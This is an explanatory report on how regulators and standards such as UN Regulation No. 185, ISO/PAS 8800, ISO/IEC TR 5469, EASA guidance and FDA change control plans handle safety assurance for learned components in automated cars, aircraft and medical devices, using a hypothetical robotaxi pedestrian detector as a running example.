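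The safety case must show that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain (ODD), which the manufacturer describes by location, road type, speed limit, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. The manufacturer identifies the hazards, explains how the design deals with them and supports the argument with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads.

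The rules require the manufacturer to show that its simulation tools are credible and to understand their limits, because an inaccurate simulator can hide failures. For example, if a simulator renders dark coats slightly brighter than a real camera would record them, a detector could pass a million simulated encounters and still miss people in dark coats on the street. The authority also judges whether the simulator, track or road was suitable for testing the claim.

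After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation that commented on the draft, describes prompt notification of critical events, a fuller report soon afterwards on critical and other significant events, and periodic reports on broader trends. An on-board recorder stores safety-related data, which investigators must be able to retrieve in standard formats. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) says monitoring should indicate early when a car no longer responds like the system that passed the original assessment, for instance after a software update. UL 4600 uses SPIs for the same purpose.

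Consumer Reports wants any American version to require more detail. Reports would state whether the car was outside its ODD, whether a system failed, whether a remote operator was involved and the distance driven under automated control. The distance matters because ten crashes in one million miles is a much higher rate than ten in 100 million.

### What an authority can refuse

Regulation No. 185 requires the manufacturer to get an approval, which an authority can withhold if it isn't satisfied. Sidley writes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or additional tests before they accept a safety claim. UN vehicle regulations also normally let an authority withdraw an approval if vehicles in production no longer meet the requirements.

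| | UL 4600 | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding from about 30 January 2027 where countries apply it | None until a country adopts it |
| Who judges the safety case | An independent assessor, possibly inside the company | The authority that grants the approval | Depends on national law |
| Numerical limit on risk | None; the developer justifies one | None | None |
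| Result of an inadequate case | No conformance with the standard | No approval | Depends on national law |

Some refusals would be straightforward. An authority can check whether the manufacturer has an audited management system, a data recorder, a description of the ODD and a process for reporting incidents. It can also run a confirmatory test to see whether the car does what the safety case predicts. If the robotaxi needs 30 metres to stop instead of the predicted 23, a claim in the safety case is false.

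It is much harder to refuse a complete and well-organised safety case because the remaining risk seems too high. The performance requirements are mostly qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but no amount of testing can show that a car will never cause one. The overall benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", but the regulation gives no crash rate for that driver.

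Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they define and apply it, may combine several methods, and can't assume the authority prefers any one of them. One company might compare crash rates, while another might use expert assessors' scores of human driving as a reference. Two companies could therefore meet the benchmark under different definitions, and one company's cars could be considerably safer than the other's.

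This flexibility is justified because no existing test settles whether an automated car is safe, and a fixed test would encourage companies to train for it. But Consumer Reports objects that the benchmark is insufficient without objective criteria. It warns that where manufacturers certify themselves, a safety case could become a company's unreviewed statement that its own car is safe. This is Leveson's problem in a legal setting, and Consumer Reports proposes independent assessment as the remedy. Under Regulation No. 185, an authority must at least make its own decision before the car goes on sale.

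The text also leaves authorities unsure how to check some of the duties. In a paper submitted in September 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. Britain asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. Formal guidance should help, but the forum will not vote on it until March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A May draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) explains the requirements without adding obligations, so it can't supply a numerical limit that the regulation lacks.

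Learned components make the authority's task even harder. Japan told the working group in October 2026 that cars in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions raise particular concerns, including results that are hard to reproduce and accidents whose causes are hard to trace. It proposed studying whether such systems need their own requirements. The robotaxi's safety case separates detecting a pedestrian from deciding to brake. A single model may not produce a separate detection that anyone can test, so engineers would have to find another way to divide the claim.

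The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through the company's processes for data, development, testing and changes, to avoid special tests for AI and a new approval for every model update. This would save a lot of work, since companies may update their models often, but approval would depend even more on assessing the manufacturer rather than the car.

Each approval decision matters more when other countries recognise it. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's rules on the competence of authorities also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval. Britain's representative said they applied only to the authority granting it. A city may therefore get robotaxis based on a safety argument that only a foreign regulator has examined in full.

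Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, criticises a similar arrangement in the EU's 2022 law in *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026). He argues that type approval never resolves the uncertainty about automated cars but leaves regulators and manufacturers to manage it after release, and that this enrols the public in a continuing experiment. The criticism also applies to Regulation No. 185, which depends just as much on monitoring in service. Monitoring can correct a mistaken safety case, but until it does, pedestrians who never agreed to the experiment bear part of the risk.

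## What does ISO/PAS 8800 ask of the trained model and its data?

The safety case for a whole car may depend on one claim about a neural network, such as that it detects nearly all pedestrians. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on supporting such claims. It applies to AI in any safety-related function of a road vehicle, including AI that only monitors another component.

### What it adds to the older standards

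ISO describes ISO/PAS 8800 as tailoring or extending two existing standards. It adapts ISO 26262 for faults, such as a chip error that corrupts a network's weights, and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, such as a detector's poor performance when the sun is low. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 doesn't. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance but doesn't need to perceive the road.

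ISO/PAS 8800 sets no minimum accuracy for a model. ISO says detailed requirements aren't possible because uses of AI vary so widely and techniques change so fast. For example, a network that detects 99% of pedestrians might be good enough in a car whose laser scanner catches most of the others, but far too poor in a car with a single camera. ISO instead offers principles for building an assurance argument, its name for the safety case of the AI part, and each developer has to choose thresholds and defend them.

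ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. Engineers working on the whole vehicle have to do it under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard, and then pass safety requirements down to the AI team. If they overlook a hazard, the AI team may never receive a requirement to address it. In the motorway example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the ISO 26262 analysis gave the perception software no safety rating. A company that stopped there would have had little reason to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to that software.

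*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects to another assumption in ISO/PAS 8800, that somebody has already converted the vehicle's acceptance criterion into error rates that the AI team can test. The paper argues that this isn't the case for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but can ask a person to take over. A limit on serious injuries per hour doesn't determine how many pedestrians a camera network may miss, because that also depends on the other sensors, the brakes and how often people step into the road.

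Annex C is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. Most of the problems are in Part 6 of ISO 26262, on software. In ISO's draft of August 2024, about six pages of the annex concern Part 6, and about one concerns Part 4, on developing a whole system. Burton (2022) notes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that ordinary software methods can still be applied to the programs that train and run a network. These methods can find a division by zero, but they aren't suited to finding that the network was trained on too few night-time pictures.

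Part 6 also calls for engineers to test software unit by unit, but a neural network has no obvious units. A separate annex gives guidance on identifying units. An engineer could treat the whole network as one unit, but testing it would reveal little about which part causes a mistake. Both annexes are informative, so developers don't have to follow them.

### From a vehicle goal to a requirement on the detector

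The hypothetical robotaxi described earlier drives on lit city streets at up to 50 km/h. It needs about 23 metres to stop, and the vehicle engineers want it to detect pedestrians from 35 metres away. This requirement is still too vague for the AI team. Burton says a team must also specify, among other things, what counts as a pedestrian, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many wrong results in a row the car can tolerate.

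The last item follows from the distances. At 50 km/h, the car covers its 12-metre margin in about 0.86 seconds. A camera that takes ten pictures per second takes about eight in that time, so the car can still stop if the network misses the pedestrian in a few of them.

Suppose one network misses pedestrians in 10% of pictures, at random. The chance that it misses the same person eight times in a row is one in 100 million. Another network misses pedestrians in only 1% of pictures, but those are all the pictures of people in dark coats. The second network is much more dangerous despite its better average, because it misses the same people every time. The AI team therefore needs limits on consecutive errors and on errors within each group of pedestrians, as well as on the average error rate.

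The team also has to refine the input space, which is the range of inputs the network should handle. For example, it turns "lit city streets" into ranges for brightness, rain, clothing, body height and posture, together with the state of the camera. Burton expresses the result as a contract in which the network's output must meet the stated guarantees whenever an input meets the stated assumptions. The team then has to justify relying on those assumptions, because something like a broken street lamp could violate them.

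### The dataset has its own lifecycle

Training data partly define what a model should do, as a written specification does for ordinary software. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore defines a dataset lifecycle with seven activities. For the robotaxi, they might look like this.

| Activity | What the team might do |
|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Ask how the data could make the detector dangerous, and notice that the camera crews worked only in summer |
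| Requirements | Call for pictures of at least 300 different people in dark winter coats, at 20 to 50 metres |
| Design | Decide where to record, how to label, and which streets to keep for testing only |
| Implementation | Record and label the pictures |
| Verification | Check that the dataset meets the written requirements |
| Validation | Check that it resembles the streets where the car will drive |
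| Maintenance | Add new pictures when the streets change, for instance when electric scooters become common |

A dataset can pass verification and still fail validation. It may include the required 300 people in dark coats, but the requirements may have left out people carrying umbrellas. Coverage percentages have the same weakness here as for test scenarios, because they depend on someone's list of features.

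Labels are a separate source of error. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, warn that manual labelling can produce many errors, which may fall mostly on certain kinds of input. Computer-generated pictures reduce this problem because the labels come from the same program that placed each pedestrian in the picture. But these pictures may look different from real ones, so the team needs another argument that the difference doesn't matter.

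Companies increasingly use trained models to label data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) describes pipelines in which such models mark objects, lanes and traffic lights, and people check difficult cases. If the labelling model misses people in dark coats in the test data, a detector that also misses them can get a perfect score, because the test labels contain the same mistake. A labelling model is a development tool, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in such tools.

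Abbaspour, Patil and their co-authors tried to turn ISO's dataset provisions into a working procedure. They found that standards give only high-level guidance and that little research explains how to convert desirable properties of data into measurable requirements. They propose linking each safety requirement to indicators for the dataset, and each indicator to evidence. Cost complicates this because planners of recording campaigns want to cover every required combination of conditions while driving as few kilometres as possible.

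### How a gap in the data becomes a collision

ISO/PAS 8800 includes a causal model, which traces how a root cause leads to an error and then to harm. Burton had urged the drafters to adopt one. His version follows the chain in ISO 21448 but starts earlier, with a limitation in the training data or network design that causes the model's insufficiency. The AI system as a whole fails only if later processing doesn't catch the model's wrong output.

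Suppose the people labelling the robotaxi's data were instructed to mark anyone with a bicycle as a cyclist. The network then learns to associate wheels with cyclists, who are usually moving along the road. When a man pushes a bicycle across the road, the network doesn't report a pedestrian, and if nothing else in the car detects him, the car doesn't brake. The root cause is an instruction written months earlier, but the team could have prevented the collision at several points in between.

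Burton works through such chains for a pedestrian detector. The table gives some of his examples in simplified form.

| Error | Possible cause | Measure during development | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian | Small changes in the picture upset the network | Train on deliberately altered pictures | Calculate how much change the network can tolerate |
| Misses a pedestrian | The training data don't cover some cases | Balance the training set | Compare with other sensors |
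| Reports a pedestrian who isn't there | Conditions have changed since training | None listed | Detect unfamiliar inputs |
| Assigns the wrong class | The network is overconfident | Correct its confidence values | None listed |

The empty entries matter when the team chooses an architecture. If no measure during operation can catch a certain error, the trained model itself has to avoid it. Burton also points out that later processing can usually catch false detections more easily than missed pedestrians. A team might therefore tune the network to report too many pedestrians and filter out the implausible ones later. It can't take this too far, because false braking is also dangerous.

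A second sensor can make up for a weak network. If the camera network misses one pedestrian in 100, and a laser scanner detects 90% of those missed, the car misses one in 1,000. Burton calls this 90% the diagnostic coverage. The team has to measure it on pedestrians the network missed, since both sensors may tend to miss the same ones.

Another option is a monitor that checks the network's output against formal rules. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one for failures that give no sign of trouble, and maps it to both ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. It argues that the monitor detects these failures and puts the car into a safe state. This makes the safety argument easier, since engineers can verify the monitor. But it works only for errors that a rule can describe. For example, a rule that people don't vanish from one image to the next would catch a flickering detection, but not a person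 the network never detected.

### Testing the detector and studying its mistakes

The team tests the trained model by itself and then the complete AI system, including any filters and checks around the model. It also has to test on the computer that will be in the car, because engineers often shrink a network or use less precise arithmetic to make it run fast enough, and this can change its results. A score from the training computers is therefore only indirect evidence about the version that customers get.

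Suppose a detector may miss no more than one pedestrian in 1,000, but it misses 40 out of 20,000, twice the 20 allowed. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team then does a safety analysis of the failures. The engineers find that 25 of the 40 pictures show people pushing bicycles, and they trace the problem to the labelling instructions, so adding more pictures labelled under the same instructions would have made it worse.

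The engineers correct the labels and retrain the network. If they repeat this until it passes, they also need new test pictures, because a network repeatedly adjusted to one test may do well on that test and badly elsewhere.

Burton and Herd describe this work as an inner loop of data collection, training, evaluation and safety analysis. If the loop doesn't produce a good enough detector, the AI team has to renegotiate with the vehicle engineers. They could add another sensor or limit the car to 30 km/h, where it needs only about 10 metres to stop. Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, but the AI team's findings may require changes to its results.

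### What a good test score can support

ISO/PAS 8800 sorts evidence for the assurance argument into categories. Burton's scheme, which he published while ISO was still drafting the document, has four.

| Evidence | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | 20 misses in 20,000 test cases |
| Tests for particular weaknesses | Results in rain, for dark coats and with noisy pictures |
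| Effectiveness of measures during operation | The laser scanner catches 90% of the misses |
| Measures during development | Rules for selecting data and reasons for choosing this kind of network |

Direct measurement looks like the strongest evidence, and for a simple function it might be sufficient. Burton's target has this form:

P(guarantee holds | assumptions hold) ≥ acceptance criterion

The probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs on the road, and nobody knows those frequencies exactly. A detector might miss 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 1% at night. It would miss 0.19% in a test set with 90% daytime pictures, but 1% in a robotaxi that operates only at night. The team needs other evidence to argue that the mixture in its test set matches the conditions of use. Burton calls the remaining step from measurements to actual performance a "leap of faith" and wants to make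 it as small as possible.

Herd and Burton (2024) tried to quantify this in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*. They trained a network to recognise German traffic signs and imagined a motorway driving function that hands control back to the driver at roadworks. In the test, the network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, so its recall, the share of real signs it recognised, was 98%. The researchers then lowered this figure step by step to allow for different kinds of uncertainty.

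| What the estimate allows for | Cautious estimate of recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| The small number of signs | 95.6% |
| Also errors in the network's confidence | 94% |
| Also test data that cover 99% of the specified conditions | 91% |
| Also test data that cover only 90% | 70% |

The adjustment for sample size is ordinary statistics. Herd and Burton give 95.6% as the lower end of a 95% interval, but that figure matches a 99% interval, and the usual 95% calculation gives about 96.2%. The later steps are more debatable because errors in the network's confidence don't change how many signs it recognised, which was 470, and because Herd and Burton assumed a range of values for coverage instead of measuring it.

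The drop to 70% comes largely from the rule Herd and Burton chose for combining doubts. Under that rule, a 10% gap in coverage has about the same effect as cutting the test from 480 signs to 16. That penalty may be too harsh if the missing conditions are easy, or too lenient if the network fails in all of them. They acknowledge that more experiments are needed to show how well their method captures the real uncertainty. Their experiment is good evidence that 98% is too optimistic as a safety claim, but weak evidence for any particular lower figure.

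Robustness results support a narrower claim. Engineers alter a picture and measure how much change the network tolerates before it makes a mistake. For small changes, they can sometimes prove that no alteration within a given limit will cause a mistake. Burton and Herd note that such proofs are practical only for a small part of the input space. A proof for one picture of a man in a light jacket also doesn't cover a picture of a woman in a dark coat.

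Uncertainty estimates can help the car react to doubtful detections, for example by slowing down when confidence is low. A network is well calibrated if about 80% of the detections to which it assigns 80% confidence are correct. But these estimates help only if the network is uncertain when it is wrong, and it may be confidently wrong about something it has never encountered.

Developers therefore add detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but these are hard to evaluate. According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, developers would first need to define precisely what counts as a familiar input, which requires a full description of pedestrians and streets. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so there are few real examples to test with. The paper suggests testing with synthetic images and running experiments to measure how much unfamiliar inputs contribute to errors.

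### Where numbers need an argument

ISO/PAS 8800 uses qualitative arguments as well as quantitative targets because each number depends on assumptions. For the robotaxi, a target of one miss in 1,000 is useful because the detector can clearly fail it. Qualitative arguments address whether the test pictures resemble the streets and whether the target is strict enough.

An annex gives an example of an assurance argument. In the August 2024 draft, the example includes "assurance claim points", where the developer gives further reasons to trust an assumption, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. For the 20,000 test cases, the developer might have to explain why the streets in the pictures are the right ones, why the labels are reliable, and why detecting people in pictures means that the car will avoid them.

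Burton and Herd applied this technique to pedestrian recognition in 2023. The weakest point they found was the definition of a pedestrian. No one can write a complete definition, so the team may not know that some relevant feature exists, and more test pictures of the kinds it already has won't fix that. One of their remedies is to change the requirement so that the car must detect every obstacle, human or not. The car could then stop for pedestrians without needing a definition of one, although it would still need to recognise people to predict where they will walk.

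They also cite earlier work in which Burton and others were able to build a convincing argument for a simple learned function because they could establish the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. Doing the same for camera perception in a city is much harder. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) write that it is often unclear how measurements of a model relate to safety requirements, or how to choose suitable target values. Ullrich and colleagues likewise found that nobody yet knows exactly how biased data, or a shift between training and operation, affects safety.

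The amount of work is another obstacle. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* cautions that engineers have to fill in and validate templates for such arguments by hand, which may not scale to large systems with several learned components. A car might have separate models for pedestrians, lanes, traffic lights and road signs, each with its own datasets and assumptions.

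### Monitoring, retraining and re-approval

ISO/PAS 8800 has the developer collect data from the road after release, evaluate the risk and periodically re-examine the assurance argument. The argument can become wrong even if the network stays the same. For example, if a city replaces its yellow street lamps with white ones, the night-time test images no longer resemble its streets.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes this as an outer loop around the development work. Good experience on the road can justify looser restrictions, but only after the developer repeats the assurance work. After bad experience, the company may have to restrict the cars or withdraw them until it has a new argument. For the robotaxi, that could mean keeping the cars off streets with the new lamps.

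Retraining is one possible response, and ISO/PAS 8800 calls for re-validation and re-approval before the retrained network is redeployed. The developer has to show that an improvement in one respect hasn't made the network unacceptably worse in another. Suppose retraining cuts total misses by a fifth, but misses of wheelchair users rise from two to six in 400 pictures. The increase could be chance, or the new network could be three times as likely to miss them. The team can't tell without more pictures of wheelchair users, however many other pedestrians the test contains.

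This is hard to reconcile with how companies now develop driving software. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel" in which cars report likely mistakes, a labelling system corrects them, and the company retrains and redeploys the model in a continuous loop. They report that Tesla's version had taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. The flywheel helps with monitoring because it finds rare cases quickly. But each retraining produces a new model, and the company has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies to it.

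ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, so the company itself decides whether a retrained model is ready for re-approval, using thresholds it chose. Where the law requires type approval, an update may also need the authority's consent.

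## How do other industries limit where a learned component may be used?

ISO/PAS 8800 allows a trained model in any safety-related function of a car if the developer can justify the choice. Other industries have been more cautious. *AI at work* (2021) notes that a 2020 ISO and IEC report on trustworthy AI left safety-critical functions to conventional devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone interrupts a beam. Some functional safety standards forbid AI outright, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024).

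TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, offers a way to decide where AI could be used. It informs developers but imposes no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has also adopted it. The report covers protective functions such as emergency stops. IEC 61508 ranks these functions below designing the danger out of a machine and above warning its users.

### Two scales for one component

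ISO/IEC first classifies AI technology by how far existing safety standards can be applied to it. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with those standards alone, as with a simple linear function whose parameters an engineer has set by hand. For Class II, the standards cover only part of the work, but known additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain technology from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

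The other scale describes the role of the AI.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A network whose output can stop a robot |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A diagnostic tool inside the system |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that helps design the robot's stop function |
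| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | A tool that helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the emergency stop has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A scheduling program kept separate from the stop function |

At level D, existing standards are enough for any class of technology, because the AI can't interfere with the safety function. At every other level, Class II technology must meet additional requirements. In 2024, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set of methods for Class III technology at those levels, so a developer who follows the report has no way to use it there.

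The report's table also allows learning after release only at level D. If a model keeps learning, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. But the accompanying text is less strict than the table, and requires only very careful consideration before anyone uses such a system at levels A to C.

### A robot, a car and a hydrogen leak

One of ISO/IEC's two worked examples is a driverless robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Its cameras feed a network that estimates distances. Conventional software turns the estimates into a three-dimensional view, checks for a safety violation and stops the motor if it finds one. The network is at level A1 because its estimates can determine whether the robot stops. The second example, a camera-based network in an automated car, is also at A1.

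ISO/IEC places both networks in Class II because engineers can name methods that address their weaknesses. For the car, these methods include having two people label each picture independently and a third label a random 10%. The test is lenient because the class depends on whether suitable methods exist, not on how well the network performs when engineers apply them. An excellent pedestrian detector and a poor one could therefore both be in Class II.

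*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system for responding to leaks when a ship takes on compressed hydrogen. A leak in a closed room can build up to a flammable concentration. An emergency shutdown then closes the valves automatically, but shutdowns are costly and disruptive. The system estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act sooner. On an open dataset, the average error of the concentration forecasts was about 1.8 times the precision of the sensors, but the data came from releases in an open-ended channel, not from a ship.

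Flehmig and colleagues put the forecaster at level D because the shutdown runs on conventional logic and works whatever the AI predicts. That classification looks too lenient. The forecaster is meant to help operators prevent shutdowns, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A wrongly reassuring forecast could lead operators to wait, leaving the shutdown as the only protection. At level C, the developers would need to show more about the model than at level D.

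### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are writing a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 sets requirements for the properties of AI, its risk factors, the development process, test methods and architectures. These requirements apply to AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The scope of Part 1 doesn't include numerical limits or prohibited uses. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, and Part 3 gives examples. Companies will have to use the series alongside the functional safety standards for their industry.

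BSI reports that experts on AI and on functional safety are drafting the series together. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a mailing-list discussion from October 2025, one contributor said the aim is to bring the discipline of functional safety to AI developers. The contributor complained of people who "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour", and said developers would instead have to manage requirements and versions and prove that their concept is valid. This is one person's account, and the draft may still change.

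The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440-3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a draft.

### When a simple part overrides the learned one

TR 5469 favours designing the system to tolerate the AI's mistakes rather than relying only on better AI. A monitor can switch to a conventional backup when it detects a problem, or a supervisor can keep the AI's commands within safe limits. Developers can also combine the outputs of several different models by voting, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

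Suppose a learned planner chooses a warehouse robot's speed, while a laser scanner and a short conventional program can override it. The robot reacts in time t and brakes at rate a. If it is moving at speed v, the distance d to the nearest obstacle has to satisfy:

d ≥ vt + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 2.4 metres to stop if it takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If its scanner detects an obstacle 1 metre away, the robot can stop in time only if it is moving at no more than about 1.2 metres per second, so a fixed speed limit of 2 metres per second would not be safe. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that simple limits on commands usually don't suit machines that respond slowly. It recommends methods from control theory that keep the whole system, including its speed and position, inside a region from which it can still avoid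 danger.

The engineers now have to prove that the scanner detects obstacles, the program applies the formula correctly and the brakes work, none of which depends on the learned planner's weights. The engineers no longer have to prove that the planner always chooses a safe speed, which would be much harder.

But this works only if the conventional part can detect the danger by itself. A scanner can measure the distance to an object without identifying it. In ISO/IEC's warehouse example, the stop depends on distances supplied by the learned network, so the network itself needs safety evidence. A monitor can also be a trained model, but then its developers have to justify it too and show that it is sufficiently independent of the model it checks.

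The system must also be able to reach a safe state. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may create a new hazard. The robot also needs more room if people walk towards it. At 1.6 metres per second, a person covers about 3.5 metres before the robot stops, so it needs 5.9 metres instead of 2.4. In a busy aisle, it might hardly move. ISO/IEC warns that tight limits can make the learned component behave just like the limiter, which removes the reason for using a learned component.

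The remaining condition is that the planner and the override must fail independently. Suppose the planner gives a dangerous command once every 100 hours and the override fails to stop one in 10,000. If the failures are unrelated, a dangerous command gets through once in a million hours. If the dust that causes the planner's error also blocks the override's scanner for 1% of dangerous commands, one gets through about every 10,000 hours. The engineers also need to limit how often the planner gives dangerous commands, unless they can show that the override stops every one. *Taming Silent Failures* notes that ISO 26262 likewise requires independent safety mechanisms that detect a sufficient share of failures.

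A person can act as the supervisor, but this can add risk. In ISO/IEC's example, an automated car is driving slowly because of black ice, and the driver, who doesn't know about the ice, takes over.

### Aviation starts with the degree of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how much authority people give it. In its March 2024 guidance, Level 1 AI assists a person, for example by pointing out another aircraft to the pilot. Level 2 AI works in a team with a person, who can override its decisions. Level 3 AI acts with little or no human involvement. The guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, and only models that finish training before they enter service.

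For those models, EASA asks for "learning assurance". The developer has to show that training has produced a model that meets its requirements and will work on data it hasn't encountered. This replaces the line-by-line traceability that aviation demands of conventional software.

For example, the developer of a network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach first specifies the ODD, which might include runway types, approach angles, light and weather. The data requirements follow from the ODD. As under UL 4600, the data must cover the ODD, with accurate labels and independent test data. The developer must also be able to trace where each image came from.

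The developer must also provide evidence of generalisation, the model's ability to perform as well on new inputs as it did on the training data. Theory can give an upper limit on the difference in performance, based on the number of training examples and how flexibly the model can fit arbitrary data. For a network with millions of weights, this limit is often useless, such as a guarantee that the error rate is below 100%. Developers therefore have to rely heavily on independent test data, and the evidence again depends on whether the tests resemble actual flights.

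In flight, the system has to monitor whether its inputs remain within the operational design domain (ODD). It can easily check altitude, approach angle and average brightness. But a camera image can be within every range the ODD lists and still differ from anything in the training data, for instance because fresh snow covers the runway markings.

The permitted role also depends on how severe the consequences of a failure could be. In its 2024 guidance, EASA expected to restrict learned components at the two highest assurance levels, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, and planned to revisit the restriction with more experience. An authority could therefore accept AI that helps a pilot look for other aircraft well before accepting AI as the sole means of landing.

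In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications, along with ways of meeting them that it would accept, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, again covers Levels 1 and 2. A planned second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, and its American counterpart SAE International are writing a more detailed process standard, ED-324/ARP6983. It covers a learned component from its data requirements to the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. The first edition applies only to models trained on labelled examples before they enter service. It was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. Without a finished standard that EASA recognises, an applicant has to agree on methods with the agency for each project.

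### Approving a medical model's updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic software as medical devices, and a manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a significant change. Hospitals may therefore wait months for an improved model. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a bounded set of future changes together with the device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI in December 2024.

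The plan describes each intended change and includes a protocol for how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The manufacturer also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new makes of scanner, provided the new version still detects at least 92% of strokes and does no worse for any age group. If a retrained version detected 94% and met the age-group condition, the company could release it without another application. It couldn't use the plan to start flagging brain tumours, because that would change what the device is for.

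An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound pictures of the heart by showing them how to move the probe. In 2021 the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. One authorisation shows that the procedure can work, but not that updates under such plans have been safe.

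A sound test protocol needs a limit on repeated attempts, a fixed minimum for performance, and new test data for each retrained version. Without a limit on attempts, a company could pass an inadequate model by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and the company tries ten on fresh test data, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Without a fixed minimum, each version may be allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, and ten updates could reduce detection from 95% to 85%.

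### Barred uses, unfamiliar inputs and changed models

| | TR 5469 | EASA's guidance | FDA change control plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which uses are barred? | None by law; no known route for Class III at levels A1 to C | No accepted route yet for Level 3 or for learning in service | Changes outside the device's intended use |
| What happens outside the tested domain? | A monitor can switch to a backup or limit the output | The system has to detect that it has left the ODD | The authorised use ends, but a doctor may go beyond it |
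| When does a changed model need new approval? | The report creates no approval; the developer repeats the affected safety work | When the change counts as major under aviation rules | When a significant change falls outside the plan |

The restrictions in the first row work differently. ISO/IEC and EASA restrict uses mostly by having no accepted method of proof for them, which stops companies that are cautious or need a certificate. These uses could become acceptable as methods improve. The FDA judges whether the evidence supports a particular medical purpose, and doesn't rule out a type of model in advance.

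The FDA's approach protects patients least when a device is used on an unfamiliar case. American doctors may use an authorised device for a purpose the FDA hasn't reviewed, and a change control plan doesn't by itself require the software to detect an unusual patient. A doctor may notice the problem, but the black ice example shows why human supervision is an uncertain safeguard. An aircraft system that monitors its ODD can at least raise an alarm if the designers listed the condition that has changed.

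The FDA is the most flexible about updates because it reviews the test for a new model before that model exists. In aviation, a retrained network is a change to an approved design. The applicant has to classify the change as minor or major, and a major change needs new approval. Both systems depend on someone being able to state in advance what the model is for and which test would show that an update had made it worse. This is feasible for a model that detects strokes in brain scans, but harder for one whose customers keep finding new uses for it.

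## How have these practices held up on public roads?

Automated cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Investigators and regulators have documented failures at Uber, Cruise and Waymo in enough detail to examine which practice should have prevented each one and what the company did afterwards.

### Tempe, 2018

A test car running Uber's automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at about 39 mph. The safety operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone.

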